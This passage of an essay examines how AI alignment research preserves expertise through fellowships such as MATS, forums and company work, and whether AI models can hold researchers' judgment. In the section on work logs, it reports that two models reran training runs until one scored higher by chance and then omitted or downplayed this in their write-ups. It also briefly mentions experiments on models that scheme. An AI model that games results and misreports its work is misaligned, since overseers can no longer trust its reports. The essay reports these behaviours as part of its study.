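The people who leave an organisation may differ systematically from those who stay. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, already disagreed at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well after researchers made it larger. Irving doubted this would hold once models became more capable than the people supervising them.

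Some of this doubt came from his own experience training models. At DeepMind he worked on Sparrow, a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Current models are far more capable and may well generalise better. But a researcher who has seen this happen will probably want to test a model on tasks unlike those in its training, even when nobody else sees a reason to.

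Irving suspects an "evaporative cooling effect", in which people who doubt that good behaviour will generalise tend to leave AI companies. Those who remain would be more confident on average, although nobody had changed their mind. The company would still have its code, its papers and people able to run the experiments, but it might lack someone who insisted on the awkward test. This is a loss only if the doubters' judgment was good, and Irving, as one of them, isn't impartial about that.

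He also gives a reason not to exaggerate the importance of individuals. He thinks many safety researchers at AI companies stay because each believes nobody else would pursue their agenda. He expects their colleagues would mostly pick up the work, so he thinks more of them should join governments or nonprofits. That is plausible when one person leaves a large company team, and research on debate did continue after he left OpenAI and DeepMind. In a speciality with 18 people it is much less plausible, because there may be no colleague who knows the work.

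Alignment researchers could check some of this directly, because most of the people who left these teams still work on AI. For example, a newcomer could try to repeat Barnes's debates from the published account alone and see whether the problem of obfuscated arguments turns up again. If it didn't, the newcomer could ask Barnes what was missing.

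## How alignment trains new researchers

Many newcomers to alignment now start with a research fellowship, spending about three months on a project under an experienced researcher. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026. The 2025 headcount for all of AI safety was about 1,100, so the fellowships may turn out about twice as many people in 2026 as the field had in 2025. The number of newcomers is somewhat lower, because some people do several fellowships. Of the more than 600 fellows Chris Clay looked at in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, over 10 per cent had gone on to another one.

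Alignment is therefore in no danger of running out of students the way invariant theory did. It is less clear how much they can learn in three months, or how many will find a job where they can use it.

### Routes into the field

Fellowships vary considerably in how much contact they offer. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a part-time, remote scheme in which mentees work 5 to 20 hours a week. MATS, which its co-director Ryan Kidd calls the largest AI safety research fellowship, is full time, and most of its fellows share an office, meals and housing.

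Structured courses usually come earlier. BlueDot Impact teaches the main arguments and research areas, and ARENA teaches practical machine learning. In winter 2023–24, MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much as someone who had finished BlueDot's alignment course. These courses suit explicit knowledge, which a teacher can present to everyone in the same order.

Shared offices help people find out who knows what. Constellation, an office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, also runs a fellowship, Astra. A former MATS fellow who joined a similar office in London told MATS that they had made friends there from several organisations, who pass on information. Dyson's crowded office in Princeton worked in much the same way.

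A doctorate gives a student far more time with one supervisor, and computer science departments have plenty of applicants who want to work on AI safety. But universities can't afford to train the largest models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, who says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best systems. Access also varies within companies, according to Transformer, and some employees say they have little more than academics. People also combine these routes. Of the 36 fellows who continued with MATS after one of its 2024 programmes, 22 per cent were doing a doctorate by that December.

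### How the largest fellowship works

MATS began in late 2021 and had supported over 500 researchers by January 2026. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15 per cent. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent.

Language models did much of the early sorting that summer, screening out applicants who clearly fell short and then grading the rest. For experimental research, half of the score was for research skills, 35 per cent for technical ability and 15 per cent for soft skills. The sorting left 804 applicants for the mentors to consider. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and MATS made its offers from these rankings.

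It is hard to tell from an application who will do well. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Depending on the cohort, the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. These figures probably understate how useful the applications are, because mentors rated only the people they had accepted, after most of the weak applicants had been rejected. Still, choosing among borderline applicants may be little better than guessing.

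The winter 2027 MATS programme lasts 12 weeks, at 40 hours a week. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps with planning and with problems that are holding up the project. A fellow who gets only the minimum will spend 12 hours with their mentor over the whole programme, probably less than the Glasgow physicists spent with Checkhov in one week.

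About 75 per cent of fellows stay longer than this, for an extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS. By then they are expected to work quite independently. Fellows also learn from one another. In a 2024 MATS survey of former fellows, 72 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. One respondent had benefited most from "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is close to what Rabi meant by learning the music of research.

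Fellows in the winter 2023–24 programme thought their research taste had improved by 1.35 points on a ten-point scale. This is weak evidence, because people with poor taste can't judge their own taste well.

### What the career figures leave out

In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, either for an organisation or independently. Only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those eligible. The true share would be about 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and about 90 per cent if they had all stayed. Clay looked up people's profiles instead of waiting for replies, and found a preliminary figure of around 80 per cent for nine fellowships, which suggests that the survey was not far off. MATS now gives 75 per cent for everyone who took part before 2026, without explaining its method.

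Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much difference the fellowship made, because MATS picks people who are able and already interested in alignment, and many of them might have entered the field anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent said they would have come without any stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. She suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the programme.

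Rejected applicants would make a natural comparison group. Thomas-Walters recommends a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff score with people just below it, assuming the two groups are otherwise much alike. MATS would have to choose the cutoff carefully. In the summer 2026 round, the score mostly decided which applicants the mentors saw. Those who only just reached the mentors almost never got a place, so applicants on either side of that line had nearly the same chance of becoming fellows. The mentors' ranked lists would work better, since 63 people on them ended up on the waiting list.

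One cohort would still be too small. Suppose that 78 per cent of the 126 people with offers were working in the field 18 months later, compared with 65 per cent of the 63 on the waiting list. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14, so it could easily be due to chance. Four cohorts of this size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. Some people on the waiting list will also have joined other fellowships, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

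In the comments under Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner, and that choosing even slightly worse fellows could do serious harm if very capable AI is only a few years away. This is a reason not to award places by lottery, but it isn't an objection to looking up what happened to people MATS has already rejected.

A comparison of careers also wouldn't show whether fellows had learned to do anything new, which matters most for preserving knowledge. MATS could test this fairly easily. It already gives some applicants a standard assessment of research taste, and it could repeat the assessment at the end of the programme with both fellows and people from the waiting list. Somebody would first have to show that the assessment measures research taste.

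### What employers say they need

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He concluded that research taste was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. His idea of taste includes keeping a project to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. Employers also told him that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision.

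According to the interviews, a shortage of experienced people is a major obstacle to growth. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. They give little weight to ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Hiring this way saves senior staff time, but fewer juniors get the experience they need to become senior.

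Fellowships ease the shortage only if some fellows go on to teach. Jesse Hoogland, for example, a former MATS fellow who helped found Timaeus, had returned as a mentor by winter 2023–24. But teaching takes time from mentors' own work, and 95 per cent of mentors in that programme said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their projects.

AI may make the shortage worse. The employers found that experienced engineers get much more out of AI coding tools, because they notice when the code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and have to rewrite it later. The employers also expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. If organisations stop giving newcomers this work, they will need another way to teach them the judgment that today's senior engineers acquired by doing it.

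Teichman presents the findings as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study. MATS also has a stake in the conclusion that the field needs more training, and it has not systematically checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

### Publishing on forums

Alignment researchers often publish on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. In the 2024 survey of MATS fellows, 45 per cent of respondents had written a LessWrong post, the most common kind of publication.

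Skipping peer review is attractive partly because it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Researchers who expect very powerful systems within a few years are reluctant to wait. They may not lose much by skipping review, because overworked reviewers in machine learning increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews.

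Forums also preserve some knowledge that journals leave out. An author can post a half-finished idea and say which part seems weakest, readers can ask about whatever they don't understand, and the exchange stays online. For instance, the arguments over MIRI's decision to part with its agent foundations team are still available because people had them in public comments.

Forum discussions work best for people who already belong. Krueger wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave three reasons for avoiding the usual venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. To join the Alignment Forum, a newcomer has to win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. People who post there and scientists elsewhere may not see each other's work. Some researchers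 who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, keep reinventing published methods.

Forum posts are also hard to find later. Authors often invent their own terms, so a search can miss an earlier post about the same idea. One former MATS fellow worried that a result would get a few upvotes and then slip "into oblivion". Newcomers need an insider to tell them which old posts still matter and which somebody has refuted. If the insiders leave, the posts will remain, but newcomers will take much longer to learn which to trust.

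### Distill and the work of explaining

The field has also tried to reward people for explaining research well. Distill, an online machine learning journal that ran from 2016 to 2021, published articles with interactive diagrams that let readers change an input and see the result. Two of its founders, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, argued that when nobody improves on the first, clumsy explanation of an idea, every newcomer has to struggle through it. They called this accumulating burden "research debt." Thurston had made a similar complaint about foliations.

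Distill's articles did a lot to make interpretability attractive to newcomers, but they took authors and editors an enormous amount of work. The volunteer editors stopped publishing in 2021. They cited burnout and had come to doubt that such articles needed a journal, since authors could publish on their own websites. Olah's team at Anthropic now does this, which keeps the style of writing alive, but an author without a company's support may find it hard to spend months on one explanation.

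### What newcomers should inherit

Alignment researchers disagree about whether this training passes on the right things. Some who work on the older theoretical questions think it mostly produces more research that is easy to judge. In their view, a newcomer who runs a neat experiment on a current model can get a mentor, a grant and then a job, while someone who spends three years confused about what it means for a mind to have values will probably get none of these, even if that is the question that matters. One proposed remedy is to pay promising newcomers for one to four years of independent work on the hardest questions.

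These critics want to pass on the founders' questions, along with a habit of attacking one's own proposals until it is clear why they fail. They generally don't want newcomers to adopt the founders' answers, and they advise people to learn what earlier researchers found but defer to them as little as possible.

Others reply that nobody knows yet which part of the problem will be hardest. Useful research often starts when somebody tries something simple and gets a surprising result, so a young field should run many experiments rather than commit to its founders' view of what matters. The founders may also have been wrong. Transformer mentions the claim that advanced AIs will be rational agents as one LessWrong has endorsed without enough support. It also cites researchers who fear that a close-knit group already convinced that AI is dangerous will read too much into experiments on scheming,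 in which models seem to deceive people to pursue their own aims.

The evidence from MATS is mixed. In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of fellows' presentations were about interpretability, which MATS thought was too much. With about 60 fellows in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers, it worried about steering the whole field by accident. But theory has not disappeared. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.2 per cent of applicants interested in theory and 6.4 per cent of those interested in experimental work. (Applicants could choose both, so this doesn't show how many fellows ended up doing theory.) One former fellow would probably have tried agent foundations if MATS hadn't intervened, while another was working with MIRI's agent foundations team shortly before it closed.

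Employers currently favour people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme. But most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect people who can invent new programmes to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. This expectation supports the critics' concern, though not their choice of questions.

The critics are probably right about the incentives, because a three-month project has to produce something in three months, whatever the organisers believe about the hard problems. That doesn't mean the field should organise itself around its founders' questions, and the studies of scientists who died suggest that newcomers with different ideas can do very influential work. The cheapest sensible course is to keep a few people working on the older questions in case those questions turn out to matter. At MATS's stipend of $1,600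 a week, ten people would cost about $2.5 million over three years, excluding housing and computing. That is less than 2 per cent of Resolution's first grant.

### What companies keep to themselves

According to MATS, people can study the work of building new safety techniques into a commercial model only at the leading AI companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ. Employers in the MATS interviews distinguished this work from research on the techniques themselves. A change that makes a model less likely to produce harmful answers must not make it worse at coding or following instructions. Interviewees suggested letting fellows practise on large shared codebases, which would teach them to find their way around one but not how a particular company makes these trade-offs.

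Companies also restrict what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that DeepMind and OpenAI tightened their rules from about 2022, as they began selling products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts, mostly for how they would look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since they might never get permission to publish. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These accounts come from a few people, and rules differ between companies and change over time.

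Secrecy can be justified, since some methods would help competitors or speed up dangerous work. Company researchers also mentor many outside fellows, and they can pass on a lot of judgment without revealing a confidential method. But they resemble the laser builders who answered visitors' questions and volunteered nothing, so a fellow who doesn't know that a company has already tried an idea has no reason to ask about it.

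Staff who change employers take their judgment with them even if they can't share details, as Leike and Schulman did when they moved to Anthropic. This spreads knowledge among companies more than it helps universities and nonprofits. Failed experiments are probably the hardest thing for outsiders to learn about, because a company has little reason to publish them and may have good reasons not to. Students who learn mainly from company papers will see the ideas that worked, and some will spend their first year on an idea that several companies have already abandoned.

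## Whether AI systems can hold what researchers know

A model trained on everything a field has written could warn a newcomer about an abandoned idea, even if the only account of it was an old forum post that used a different name for it. But the model could do this only if someone had described the failure. A harder question is whether a model can also hold what researchers never write down, such as which papers they ignore and why.

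### Why physicists ignored a paper

Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders and the sapphire measurements, takes up this question with the computer scientist Simon Thorne in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They start from an earlier survey in which Collins sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, which argued that standard detectors, in which light travels through a vacuum, could not do what their builders believed. One physicist remarked that the professor clearly knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists recognised this one as fringe work and chose not to study it further.

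The physicists had never heard of the author or the journal, whose contributors mostly cited one another, and they thought the paper looked like one more attack on relativity. Collins added that their training had taught them where to direct their attention. Somebody could turn a few of these reasons for doubting the paper into rules, such as a limit on self-citation, but the right limit is hard to set. Physicists also make exceptions. Because Joe Weber had earned their respect, they considered his claim that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had thought.

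Collins and Thorne argue that scientists acquire this judgment mostly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models can't join. Some of the talk is eventually written down, as the advice to keep the laser's lead short was, but by then the researchers are talking about newer things.

This is a plausible account of how physicists learn, but Collins and Thorne tested models on a puzzle, not on whether they would reject the fringe paper. In the original puzzle, a game-show contestant who wants to win a car picks one of three boxes. One holds the car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles the chance of winning the car by switching to the remaining box. In April 2025, Collins and Thorne asked 20 models whether a contestant should switch after an apocalypse. All 20 recommended switching, but the ten people whose answers Collins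 and Thorne counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

The puzzle provides little evidence about expert judgment, since people can recognize the value of a goat without spending years among physicists. The models are also old now. Collins and Thorne expected later models to solve the puzzle once people had written about it, so a later success wouldn't count against their theory.

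Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that models fail whenever a question has no written discussion to draw on, now looks too strong. Axiom's agents proved a new theorem while repairing the classification of finite simple groups. Collins and Thorne do allow that machines may contribute to what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on the rules that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Computer-checked mathematics arguably fits that description, but most alignment research doesn't.

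### Who chooses what the model reads

A small field that built a model from its own papers would have to decide which papers to include. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this choice can matter. Two physicists scored GPT-5.1's answers about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, between 6 and 10 out of 10. The team then gave the same model ten fringe papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. Most of its scores fell to zero or close to it, although its answers remained fluent.

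The model was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it couldn't recognise fringe work. Successors risk inheriting the builder's choice of papers without being able to see or judge it.

Collins and colleagues also asked a panel of models to write a journal article reporting that LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, had discovered a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of ten solar masses. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be that heavy. None pointed out that the frequency of the system's waves would be too low for LIGO to detect. However, the team didn't ask the models whether the discovery was possible, and it doesn't name them.

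### Learning beside the experts

Collins's own career gives some reason to think a model could learn from conversation. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts how, after long immersion among gravitational-wave physicists, he could join their technical discussions without being a physicist, an ability he called interactional expertise. Collins and Thorne accept that a model placed in the same community might learn the same way, though they think it would lack the general physics training that specialists receive first.

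A model that could hold researchers' tacit knowledge would have to improve with experience, and recent models have begun to do so. Ou, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game. Such a model would also have to work out what its colleagues take for granted. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the research group Epoch AI's regular work, including planning research projects, which requires gathering context. The two best models averaged 65 per cent.

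These tests are much easier than several years in a research group. Researchers would also have to agree to have their conversations recorded for the model. The laser builders who withheld some of what they knew from visitors probably would not have spoken more freely while being recorded.

### Three tests of research judgment

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models would prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. A model wrote the proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores came from confident researchers and differed by at least two points.

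The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. The margin of error for each model was about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models, but Fable 5 probably does agree less often than another researcher would. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs written in answer to different questions. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

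The researchers' disagreements with each other matter just as much when a field loses a colleague. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before discussion. It was 68 per cent afterwards, but part of the rise came from counting only the judgments they felt strongly about. Some disagreements had also arisen only because somebody misread a proposal. Talking may still help experts converge, as Collins would expect. If two experienced researchers often disagree, a model that perfectly imitated one of them would not preserve the other's view.

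*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments once somebody has set the problem. It used eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested described each experiment, a separate AI coder carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the paper compared the models with the best human attempt.

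Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. A model that needed 20 hours to match the score an expert reached in 40 would count as twice as efficient. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

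Epoch AI gave two models the harder problem of inventing a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to match an improvement that human researchers had recently achieved with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human gain, or 35 per cent on a generous reading, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

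The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the paper, but neither model matched the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried the technique but abandoned it after several bad results.

### Why the results differ

Models do best when they get quick feedback on whether they were right. In TasteVal, every experiment produced a score, so a model could recover from a poor first choice. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, that public benchmarks can already measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced these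 failures.

A model judging proposals gets no feedback from results, because nobody runs the experiments. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, but that is the right measure if the aim is to preserve their judgment. Opus 5.5's success at choosing experiments doesn't show that it learned what the experts know, since it may have reached good results by a different method. A field could therefore lose its experts' judgment and still make progress, at least on problems with a clear score.

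To invent a method, a researcher has to find a promising idea, make it work and recognise whether the improvement is real. Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the task may not have required one. Epoch AI compared its models with a successful published paper, a standard that most human projects would probably also fail to meet.

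Two other studies suggest that models locate promising areas more easily than they make progress in them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by models with papers published in the same four fields in 2026. The models had read each field's literature up to the end of 2025. They found the general directions much more easily than the specific approaches. This is close to a direct test of whether reading a field's papers is enough to think like its members, although the most popular approaches aren't necessarily the best. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the answers.

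None of the tests here measured the ability to choose which problems are worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste. This is the judgment a small field is most likely to lose with its founder.

### What work logs can record

An AI agent's log can include every instruction, setting and failed attempt, whether or not anybody thought it important. Human researchers almost never keep such a record. If the breast-cancer laboratories had used automated equipment with a log like this, the log would probably have included the stirring speed.

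Logs can also contain what a write-up leaves out. Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned this and Sol's omitted it, but the logs showed that both models knew the repeats would inflate their results. Fable 5 had described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

People leave a similar record when they work through an AI agent. The experts in TasteVal had to describe every experiment to the AI coder, so Jaffe and Sherburn could see how they worked. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. The experts' habit resembles the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov, and a newcomer could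 learn about it by reading the logs.

Researchers with several logs of the same task can also compare attempts that worked with attempts that didn't, which the engineers who revived Fogbank couldn't do at first. Somebody still has to notice which difference matters. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor to search their logs for cheating, then checked each suspected case themselves, but a helpful habit nobody has recognised is harder to search for than a broken rule.

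A log would still miss the ideas an expert considered but never typed, and what colleagues said over lunch. It would show that an expert distrusted a small improvement, but not the years of disappointing results that made the expert cautious. In a laboratory, it would miss anything people did by hand, such as greasing a thread. Many of the most useful logs will also belong to companies, which have the same reasons to keep them private as they have to keep failed experiments private.

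### If AI does the junior work

Agents may also reduce the number of people who learn by doing. There is good evidence that agents can do much of the work newcomers traditionally start with, including all the engineering for those two unpublished papers. The work of people who already have jobs is changing too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI has risen since January 2025. The company noted that use of its coding agent and the supply of computing power both grew over the same period, so the agent may not explain the whole increase.

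The idea that these changes will leave a field with fewer skilled people is still a prediction. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors, but the tests above measured what agents could do, not how much people learned by using them. Running more experiments could even speed up newcomers' training, if they design the experiments themselves and think about the results.

A modest fall in junior posts could eventually end a small speciality. In the earlier model of research lineages, each expert trained an average of 1.2 successors. If AI eliminated a fifth of those places, the average would fall to 0.96, and every lineage would eventually die out. In the meantime, the speciality might publish more papers than ever, because the remaining experts would have AI agents to help them.

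The arrangement in TasteVal suggests one way to keep teaching newcomers. They could plan experiments for an AI coder, predict each result before seeing it, and compare their choices with an expert's log of the same problem. This would give them far more practice in a week than writing all the code by hand. But newcomers who never write or check the code may not learn to notice when a result comes from a bug. They would also need some practice without the agent, because Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result their agents reported.
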